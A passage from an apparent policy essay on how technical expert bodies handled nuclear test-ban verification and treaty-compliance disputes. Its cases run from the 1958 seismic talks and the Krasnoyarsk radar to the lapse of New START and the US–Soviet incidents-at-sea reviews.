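The group met once or twice a year for 20 years. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was its scientific secretary throughout, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. It kept meeting through the collapse of détente and the arms build-up of the early 1980s, when there was no serious prospect of a test ban.

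It also tested its designs, in three global trials.

1. In 1984 stations sent in summary measurements, such as the time when a wave arrived and how strong it was, over the weather services' telegraph network.
2. In 1991 they also exchanged the recorded waveforms, which let analysts in other countries check the readings for themselves.
3. From 1 January 1995 stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington, which processed it and published lists of events. Ringdal (1996) described this trial as the culmination of the group's work.

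Political leaders took up the question again after the Cold War. In 1994 the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Its negotiating mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, told delegates to take the group's work into account. They finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, close to the number of land posts in the 1958 report. It also detects pressure waves in air and water and samples the air for radioactive material, so it uses three of the four methods of 1958 and a version of the original network.

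The group's experience supports the case for both narrow and political mandates. By staying out of the political question, the experts were able to cooperate for 18 years without a mandate to negotiate. Their work changed no government's policy in that time, but once governments wanted a ban, the negotiators had a working network to copy. This probably saved years, since the group's third trial was already running while diplomats were still arguing over the treaty's text.

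The question the group had left alone arose again when the treaty reached the US Senate. In 1999 senators voted against ratification. Opponents argued, among other things, that another country could hide a small test, perhaps in a cavity. The treaty has not entered into force, although its monitoring stations operate.

### Two explosions in 1988

A dispute about the size of Soviet nuclear tests led to a joint experiment. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Americans estimated the yields of Soviet tests from seismic waves, and some estimates seemed to be above the limit.

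Part of the problem was geology. The Americans knew the exact yields of their own tests in Nevada, so they could work out what magnitude a given yield produced there. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained that the rock beneath the Soviet sites at Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya carried certain seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada. A Soviet test therefore looked larger from a distance than a Nevada test of the same yield. A government that ignored the difference could mistake a legal test for a violation.

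The Reagan administration did not trust corrections of this kind and wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used the shock wave that spreads through the rock just after an explosion. Lamb explains that the wave moves faster when the yield is larger. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the device. The wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and an instrument on the surface records how quickly it shortens. Foreign technicians must work close to a nuclear weapon, so the method is much more intrusive than a seismometer in another country.

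Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at their Moscow summit in 1988 to try out the methods together. Each country would explode a device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion. They carried out the first test in Nevada in August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

Seismologists could then compare their remote estimates with measurements from the site. For the Semipalatinsk explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two types of seismic wave to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons, close to the figure from the cables. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 kilometres and got 118 kilotons. The two seismic estimates differed by less than 5%, and both were well below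 the limit.

The governments and the seismologists could draw different lessons from the experiments. On the day of the second test, a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. But the seismic results suggested that scientists could estimate yields well from a distance once they had calibrated against a known explosion, which weakened the case for CORRTEX's cables. The two governments eventually allowed both methods in a new protocol to the 1974 treaty, which took effect in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet nuclear test.

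The 1988 work was far more successful than the 1959 meeting. In 1959 the delegates argued over one side's records of its own explosions, while in 1988 each side took its own instruments to the other's site. The scientists in 1988 also had a narrower question to answer, since they had to find the yield of a particular explosion rather than judge whether a network would detect every violation worldwide. Their leaders had already agreed that they wanted an answer.

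### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States and Russia had removed many nuclear weapons from service by the mid-1990s, and they wanted to show the world that the plutonium inside would not go back into weapons. On 17 September 1996 the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, launched the Trilateral Initiative to enable the IAEA to verify this material. According to the Acronym Institute, they set up a joint group to study the technical, legal and financial issues, with a new Russian storage site at Mayak and one or more American sites in mind.

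Ordinary IAEA inspections would not work, because inspectors who measure a piece of plutonium in detail can learn how to build a warhead. That would spread nuclear weapons to other countries. But inspectors who could not measure anything would have to trust the owner's account.

The joint group's answer was to measure the material inside a sealed system that showed the inspector only a yes or no. Instruments checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum amount, while a filter blocked the detailed readings. The owner needed to be sure that the system would not leak secrets, and the inspector needed to be sure that the owner had not rigged it to show a yes. Researchers now working on how to check AI systems without exposing them face a similar problem.

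By 2001 the group had developed equipment and concepts for this (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Thomas Shea headed the IAEA's work on the project. The three parties had also negotiated a model legal agreement, which the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood thinks could still be the basis for real ones. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had committed politically to IAEA verification of such material, but the project did not legally bind either government. The ministers and the head of the IAEA reviewed the project in Vienna on 18 September 2001, and it ended the next year. Shea later wrote that the new administrations in both countries had decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

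It is harder to say how far the technical work was to blame. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that former officials and experts at a panel in Vienna years later agreed that the parties could have overcome the remaining technical difficulties. Some of those panellists had worked on the project, so they had reason to think well of it. Political support also ran out before the parties had agreed on a complete technical framework, so the time the work took may have helped to end the project.

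Work of this kind can still be useful later. After 18 years the seismologists had also produced only trials and reports, and then the diplomats needed them. If experts start developing ways to verify an agreement only once governments want one, the governments may lose interest before the experts finish. The Trilateral Initiative's methods would be available if Washington and Moscow ever wanted them, as long as someone keeps the equipment and knowledge up to date.

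### What was left for governments

In all these cases the experts could say what would happen under given conditions. For example, they concluded that a network of 170 posts would identify most five-kiloton explosions, and that an inspector would learn only three facts about plutonium placed in a particular box. Their answers were often good, and scientists on both sides accepted several that were awkward for their own governments.

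The experts could not say how much certainty a government needs, because that depends on what a rival would gain by cheating successfully, how likely the rival is to try, and what the government would give up by letting inspectors in. Two governments can read the same detection figures and reach opposite conclusions because they fear different things. The 1959 meeting failed partly because the delegates were in effect arguing about this question in terms of magnitude scales. The Group of Scientific Experts avoided the argument by leaving the question out of its mandate, and in 1988 Reagan and Gorbachev had settled enough of it before the scientists arrived.

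The record also shows the risk of using technical talks to put off a decision. American officers complained in 1958 that a successful expert report had committed their country to a policy it had not chosen, while Khrushchev had feared that expert talks would delay a ban. Both were partly right. The report led to negotiations within ten weeks, but the uncertainty in it then gave each government a reason to hold out for the next four years.

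## Can a technical commission resolve disputes over treaty compliance?

Even after two governments have agreed how much certainty they need and signed a treaty, each still has to judge whether the other is complying. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither government let the other's inspectors in. Each relied on satellites and other remote sensors, which could show a new silo but often not its purpose. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with such questions.

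### How the commission worked

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty provided for the commission. The two governments set it up in a memorandum of 21 December 1972 and gave it regulations the following May. Its members could discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without accusing its rival of cheating. They could also consider amendments and further limits on weapons, which goes well beyond a technical-only mandate. In practice they worked mostly on procedures and on each other's complaints.

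Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year and took turns chairing. The American president appointed the US commissioner. Sidney Graybeal, who held the post from 1973 to 1976, had spent 14 years at the CIA studying foreign missiles. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 243* (1986) gave each participating agency a representative on the American team.

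The commission's meetings were private, and neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. In September 1979 Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, then the commissioner, explained the rule to senators in a secret hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records in declassified form. Buchheim thought privacy had made the exchanges "rather candid and direct", and said the executive branch told congressional committees about any understanding the commission reached. Graybeal added that Washington could publish anyway if it decided that doing so was in its interest.

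The commissioners could sign procedures that bound both governments, but they could not rule against either one because the commission had two sides and no neutral member. On the American side, intelligence agencies and policy officials studied each suspicious event, and the president, not the commissioner, decided whether to raise it.

### Scrapping old launchers

Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union could have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but any above 740 had to replace older launchers that it took out of service. The two governments left the commission to define "out of service." The definition mattered because a crew can reload an empty silo.

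The commission required each old launcher to be dismantled so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. The Americans had no launchers to scrap, so they could be strict. They proposed a detailed list of steps and, by Graybeal's estimate, got about 80% of what they asked for. When a new submarine left port for sea trials, the Soviets had to start dismantling the launchers it replaced and finish within four months. They reported their progress on the first day of each session. The procedures took effect on 3 July 1974, and the Soviets asked to keep them secret.

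In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above 740, but they reported 23. The CIA checked and found that the Soviet figure was right and that the Soviets had already begun scrapping 34 old launchers to make up for the extra ones.

By early 1976 the Soviets had missed the deadline for 41 old launchers. American officials decided to complain, but the Soviets admitted the delay before the Americans could raise it. They blamed technical difficulties, promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then.

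A State Department account, printed with the hearing, reported that the Soviets kept both promises, although the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson had written that the work dragged on until October. Graybeal told the senators that this was the only clear violation of the commission's procedures he knew of. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said he had no evidence that Moscow ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed.

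The remedy fit the violation because new submarines had to stay in port until the old silos were gone, which gave Moscow its own reason to hurry.

### What counted as "an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty barred each side from testing ordinary air defences "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. Without this rule, a country could have turned its anti-aircraft network into a nationwide missile defence. But the treaty did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation announced its own reading, which covered a radar that tracked a test warhead as it fell back through the atmosphere but exempted radars used for safety at a test range.

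In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was tracking long-range missiles as they flew into a test range for missile defences. The Soviets could have been starting to upgrade the SA-5, or using a convenient radar to measure their own tests. The Americans called a special session of the commission in early 1975 and raised several compliance questions for the first time. On the SA-5, the Soviets denied any testing in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety. The activity stopped shortly afterwards.

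The commission then tried to prevent a repeat. Pavel Podvig describes in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) how the two sides settled "grey" areas of this kind through agreed statements, including one on testing in an ABM mode. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* covers what counts as a test range and how each side may use air defence radars there.

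Graybeal had mixed feelings about precise treaty limits. He thought an exact limit could invite a rival to design a weapon that stayed just inside it, while general wording left room to challenge anything suspicious. But an accused government can also use general wording to deny that it has done anything wrong. The SA-5 case went well because the Soviets stopped, for whatever reason, so nobody had to prove what the radar had been for.

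Three other disputes of the 1970s went in similar ways, or showed where the method ran out.

- In 1973 the Americans spotted silos of a new design at Soviet missile sites. Building more missile silos would have broken the Interim Agreement. The Soviets said that they were control centres, later intelligence fitted that explanation, and Washington closed the question in 1977.
- In 1975 a new missile defence radar appeared on the Kamchatka peninsula, where the treaty allowed one only if Kamchatka was already a test range. It was unclear whether it was, because Soviet negotiators had neither confirmed nor denied an American list of ranges in 1972. The two sides now agreed that the Soviet Union had two such ranges and that Kamchatka was one of them.
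- The Interim Agreement prohibited turning silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two governments had never agreed what "heavy" meant. The Americans complained about the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced. The commission set the matter aside, and the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, wrote a definition.

In the SS-19 case, the Soviets refused the American definition of a heavy missile in 1972 and later built a missile larger than it allowed. No expert could have found a violation, because the rule Washington wanted to apply was not in the agreement.

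### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Under the ABM Treaty, each side could build new radars to warn of missile attack only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. An inland radar of this type could also guide a defence of the surrounding territory. Washington took the discovery seriously because such radars take years to build, and a country that already had them would have a head start on a nationwide defence, according to an American statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988).

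General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the Siberian radar broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviets answered that it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. A classified American study concluded that the radar could not do that job, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

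As in the dispute over the odd silos, one side reported something suspicious and the other gave an innocent explanation. But this time the explanation was false, and officials in Moscow knew it. In an internal note dated 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, an official who worked on arms control, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced into the country, and that the Americans disputed Moscow's "numerous explanations". More evidence about the antenna could not have helped the commission, because the Soviet government already privately accepted what the evidence showed.

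Another Soviet paper in the same collection, which advised leaders on what to say at a summit, suggested that as a last resort Moscow offer to dismantle the radar if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. It also advised leaving the remaining American accusations to the commission instead of discussing them at the summit. Soviet officials thus used the commission for complaints they did not intend to act on.

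The dispute peaked in August 1988, at the two governments' regular five-year review of the treaty. Ellis was in the American delegation, but William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, led it, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library. Burns's Soviet counterpart told him that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, and suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space. Burns insisted that it had to be destroyed, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks shows.

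The review broke up on 31 August. Washington said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow later handed the radar to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with Washington insisting on an admission that Moscow was determined not to give.

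Mikhail Gorbachev, however, wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met the American secretary of state, James Baker, in Wyoming. Shevardnadze admitted that Krasnoyarsk was an early warning radar and said the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money, according to the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk (2019). The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation". He suggested that the leadership had only gradually understood this, though Katayev had recorded the violation almost three years earlier. Shevardnadze answered complaints, apparently from the military, by saying that giving up the radar saved the ABM Treaty and opened the way to a strategic arms agreement, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

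The six-year argument ended because the Soviet leadership came to want something else more than it wanted the radar. If Shevardnadze's explanation was true, the Americans were right that Moscow had broken the treaty but probably wrong about why. A frank answer in 1983 might have calmed American fears of a nationwide defence, but Starodubov could hardly have given one, because it would have meant admitting the breach.

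### Did the commission bury violations?

Opponents of the SALT agreements in the Reagan administration saw the Krasnoyarsk radar as evidence of the commission's flaws. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger compared the commission to a memory hole in which American complaints vanished. In the critics' view, private talks let Moscow stall for years without public consequences, and American diplomats who valued the process had a reason to keep it going. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the State Department of treating the radar as a "mere technical violation" that called only for more persuasion.

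Graybeal and Krepon defended the commission in *SCC: neglected arms control tool* (1985), calling it "little known, poorly understood, and centrally important" to arms control. They pointed to powers that governments were not using, such as working out amendments when a treaty's wording caused trouble. Buchheim had earlier told the Senate that the commission worked "rather well". At the same hearing, Graybeal said that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders called it a violation, and that he knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had stopped the Americans from making their point.

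Both men were judging their own work, and they testified while the Carter administration was trying to get SALT II through the Senate. Still, the record of the 1970s mostly supports their judgment. None of the eight questions the Americans raised under SALT I ended with the Soviet Union keeping a forbidden weapon, although it did keep the SS-19, which Washington had tried to forbid.

The administration published its findings on Soviet violations in 1984 and also raised the Krasnoyarsk radar through diplomatic channels outside the commission, so the charge that the commission suppressed the issue is hard to sustain. The commission was unable to make Moscow act. Weinberger's side had a better point about the harm of delay, because the Soviets kept building the radar while their delegates repeated the story that it was for tracking objects in space.

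Washington also caused some of the commission's weakness. *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the period, argues that the administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful talks there harder. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a Los Angeles Times commentary, claimed that opponents of SALT had essentially destroyed the one body that might have confirmed or disproved the accusations.

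Even so, the commission could still do routine business. In June 1985, two years into the quarrel over the radar, it signed two new understandings, one on the ABM Treaty and one on a 1971 agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. Defenders of the commission could take this as proof that patient work survives a bad dispute, though critics could say that Moscow was enjoying normal relations while it broke the treaty.

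Graybeal had advised judging each compliance question on its merits, without linking it to others. In 1988 the United States tied the radar to every future arms agreement, and the Soviets gave way a year later. His advice may still have been right for small cases. If the United States had held up SALT II over late paperwork on a few launchers, the Soviets would have had good reason to stop reporting their own delays.

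### The missile Russia would not explain

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It created a Special Verification Commission to "resolve questions relating to compliance", and either side could call a meeting. The governments stopped using the commission after the last of the banned missiles were eliminated. *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif, 2016) reports that it did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

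In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. After talks between senior officials failed, it called a meeting of the commission, which took place in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended because they too had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the United States and Russia set out their concerns at this session without making any progress. A second session followed in December 2017.

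The dispute was about how far the missile could fly, which engineers could have established, but the Russians did not want to discuss it. According to the State Department (2018), Moscow did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its Russian name, 9M729. Russian officials then said that its range was under 500 kilometres and refused to give details of its capability or testing. By the same account, technical experts from both countries had met five times since 2014, twice in the commission and three times outside it.

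Moscow also complained about American missile defences and armed drones. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that the commission work out how Russia could demonstrate the 9M729's range. American experts would have needed to examine the missile closely, because a cruise missile can fly less far than its fuel allows, so one short flight would not show its maximum range. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch container to foreign military officers in Moscow. The United States did not attend, saying that a static display proved nothing, and left the treaty that August.

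Unlike the Krasnoyarsk case, the 9M729 dispute has produced no published Russian note or ministerial confession, so outsiders depend on American intelligence for the claim that Russia broke the rule on purpose. Russia's refusal to explain a missile that it said was legal counts against it, though a government may also keep the details of a legal weapon secret. The commission's long inactivity did not help, since the officials met under the treaty for the first time to hear an accusation that Washington had made publicly two years earlier.

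### New START: from routine to refusal

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission resembled the old model more closely than the INF body did. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Statement on the Postponement of the Meeting* describes it as a technical body that normally met at least twice a year. The Consultative Commission's work included settling how much missile-test data the two sides would exchange each year.

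The commission failed to settle some technical questions even when relations were better. From 2018, Russia complained that the United States had converted certain bombers and submarine launch tubes in a way Russia could not check, so it could not be sure they no longer counted under the treaty. The two sides were still arguing about this years later.

On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the commission last met in October 2021. In August 2022, six months after its full invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. Visas and flights are practical problems of the kind a technical commission should be able to solve. The two sides arranged to meet in Cairo from 29 November, partly because Russia no longer regarded Switzerland as neutral. *Russia Delays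 Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reported that Moscow called the meeting off the day before it was due to start.

Russia first described the meeting as postponed. By early 2023 it refused to set a new date because of American policy on Ukraine, and the State Department reported that it could no longer certify Russia's compliance. Cara Abercrombie, an American official, said that cancelling the meeting was itself a violation, according to the Arms Control Association (2023). That February, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped sending the data the treaty required, though both governments said they would stay within its limits.

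Russia stopped hosting inspectors and sending experts to the commission in order to put pressure on Washington over the war in Ukraine. Nobody had discovered a secret silo or an illegal missile. The commission could do nothing about the breach, because part of it was Russia's refusal to attend.

### After the treaty expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026, and the commission's work ended with it. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer because he wants a treaty that includes China (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

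According to the Kremlin, American and Russian negotiators who met in Abu Dhabi agreed that new arms control talks should begin as soon as possible. At the end of September its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the talks should have started "yesterday" because the subject would need long negotiations between experts, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

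On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that it gave no timetable. Xi proposed a mechanism for communicating in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Experts could help run such a mechanism, but they could not revive the old commissions, because without a treaty there are no agreed limits to break.

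### Ambiguity, error and deliberate breach

| Dispute | Kind | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet silos of a new design, 1973 | Ambiguous event | Closed in 1977, after a Soviet explanation that later intelligence supported |
| SA-5 radar, 1973–75 | Ambiguous event | The activity stopped, and an agreed statement followed |
| Radar on Kamchatka, 1975 | Ambiguous text | Closed by agreeing on a list of test ranges |
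| Late dismantling of 41 launchers, 1976 | Missed deadline | Closed by a new date and a halt to sea trials |
| SS-19 missile, 1975 | Gap in the text | Passed to the SALT II negotiators |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Deliberate breach | Settled between foreign ministers |
| 9M729 missile, 2014–19 | Deliberate breach, by the American account | Never settled; the United States left the treaty |
| New START inspections and meetings, 2022–26 | Open refusal | Never settled; the treaty expired |

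Simple mistakes, like missed deadlines, are among the easier disputes for a commission to resolve. In the 1970s the Soviets reported that they had dismantled some surplus test launchers according to the agreed procedures, but the work on several fell slightly short. The Americans knew the launchers were useless, so they asked only for more careful reports.

The commissions resolved the disputes over ambiguous events, ambiguous treaty text, errors and the missed deadline, but none over a deliberate breach. The middle view, that experts need a political mandate, fits this record well. In the resolved disputes, both governments still wanted the treaty to work and needed someone to sort out the details.

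This reasoning could be circular, however, if a dispute is called ambiguous because it ended quietly. Nobody outside Moscow knows whether the SA-5 tests were innocent or a deliberate probe that the Soviets dropped when the Americans noticed. Graybeal himself said that the Soviets had tested American will. If the tests were a probe, the commission stopped a deliberate breach early.

Whether a dispute gets resolved may depend as much on how hard the problem is to fix as on intent. A government can easily switch off a radar during missile tests or finish overdue work. Tearing down a huge radar is expensive and humiliating, and a government that gives up a finished missile loses money and a weapon. This suggests that a commission is most useful early, before the accused government has spent much or said much in public. The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar soon after finding it, but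 the building was already up. It took the 9M729 missile to the commission two years after publicly accusing Russia, and Russia began deploying the missile within months of the first session.

The United States and China have never had a body like the old commission where they could discuss suspicions about each other's nuclear activities. In 2026 Washington accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and according to the Arms Control Association, officials from the two countries have discussed the charge quietly on the sidelines of other meetings. A faint seismic signal from a test site is the kind of ambiguous event that the old commission handled best.

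## Do joint bodies keep working through a crisis?

A commission can clear up an ambiguous event only if both delegations attend. Russia stayed away from New START's commission in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. By contrast, an American naval delegation flew to Moscow in May 1980 for yearly talks about incidents at sea, less than five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and while President Jimmy Carter was organising a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Both bodies were largely technical and rested on signed agreements, so those features cannot explain why only one kept meeting.

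### Rules for captains and pilots

In the 1960s Soviet and American ships followed each other closely, and captains sometimes steered across a rival ship's bow to make it turn away. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* cites the historian David Winkler, who attributed these incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis and to the war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets closer together.

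Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The two sides negotiated in October 1971, the same week they announced President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow, and again in May 1972, days before the trip, which gave both navies a deadline.

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and pilots may not do aerobatics over one. As a rule, each navy gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet negotiators wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused. The rules apply only outside territorial waters and do not restrict where a fleet may sail.

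Complaints go through the naval attachés, so diplomats do not first have to decide whether an incident is worth a quarrel. Once a year, delegations from the two navies review the incidents together.

Other governments copied the arrangement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

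### Did dangerous encounters become rarer?

Scholars usually cite American figures showing that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. There are several reasons to doubt that the agreement caused all of this drop.

Officers decide what counts as serious, and after 1972 they had a list of rules to judge by, which could have raised or lowered the count. The Soviet navy published no count. American forces also left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one of the causes Winkler identified. But the Soviet fleet kept growing and sailed further from home, so the two navies still had plenty of chances to collide.

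Evidence about particular practices is more convincing than the totals. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes a news conference that John Lehman, President Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, held three weeks after the 1983 review. Lehman said that when American officers noticed a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next meeting, "and those practices stopped." The Soviets complained about American pilots flying up alongside their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman wanted a much bigger navy to confront the Soviet one, so he had little reason to exaggerate the success of an agreement from the years of détente.

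### The reviews of 1973 and 1980

The first serious test came in October 1973, 17 months after the signing, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The superpowers backed opposite sides, and by the end of the month more than 90 Soviet ships and about 60 American ones were in the Mediterranean. Soviet ships trailed the American carriers and practised attacking them. The two fleets did not collide or open fire, and their crews mostly kept to the rules on manoeuvring. But the agreement did not address the main danger, which was that each fleet had missiles ready to fire at the other at short range.

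In April 1980 the US Navy sent the landing ship Harlan County to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times in a week, and two more incidents followed that month. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, which was due to start in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already considered delaying it or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan.

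A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. He said that if the Americans did not attend, the Soviets could claim that the agreement was broken and had to be renegotiated. The review was also the place to complain about violations, and the Americans now had eight to raise. His argument won, and the delegation attended the review.

The Americans showed their displeasure by turning down the lavish entertainment outside Moscow that the Soviets usually offered. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Reagan administration also limited the social events. Visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a hardware store in the Virginia suburbs. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who thought the Standing Consultative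 Commission buried American complaints, banned his delegation from overnight trips outside Moscow but let the talks go ahead. Winkler reports that the sessions of 1981 to 1983 were cordial.

Washington punished Moscow by cancelling the dinners but kept the meeting. When a joint body has no ceremonial events to cancel, a government that wants to protest has to cancel the work itself.

The agreement's limits became visible again in February 1988, when two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships were asserting a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, and the agreement does not cover territorial waters. The foreign ministers settled the legal question at a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989. Naval officers could not have settled it, because their governments disagreed about whether the ships had a right to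 be there.

### Meetings continue but the close passes do too

The INCSEA reviews continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In the spring of 2016, Russian aircraft flew very low past an American destroyer in the Baltic, and a fighter rolled over the top of an American reconnaissance plane. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) called such episodes "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old agreement. Delegations met that June, but sources differ on the location. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* gives it as Moscow, while Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016) gives it as Naples.

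Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said in late July that the Americans had used the meeting to tell the Russians that this behaviour was "just not helpful". Stars and Stripes reported two more close encounters in the Mediterranean during the previous month. Lehman said in 1983 that harassment stopped after a complaint, but in 2016 it seems to have continued. One likely explanation is that the Soviet navy of the 1980s wanted to control reckless captains, whereas Moscow in 2016 was ordering close passes to warn NATO off, and a review can correct a pilot's mistake much more easily than an order.

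The two navies met again in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington in July 2019. The latest session either side has confirmed was in Moscow in May 2021. After Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Winkler thought the strain could justify Western governments in withdrawing from their agreements, but he noted that the negotiators had designed them for such times. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, found it unclear how well existing mechanisms would cope.

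In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. They could deal with one collision by phone, but a call does not replace a yearly review of the patterns behind many encounters.

### Washington and Beijing consult first and write rules later

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 1998, commits their defence ministries only to consult about safety at sea and contains no rules for captains or pilots. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days until diplomats negotiated their release. Washington wanted to discuss how dangerously the fighter had flown, while Beijing wanted to know why the American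 plane was there at all.

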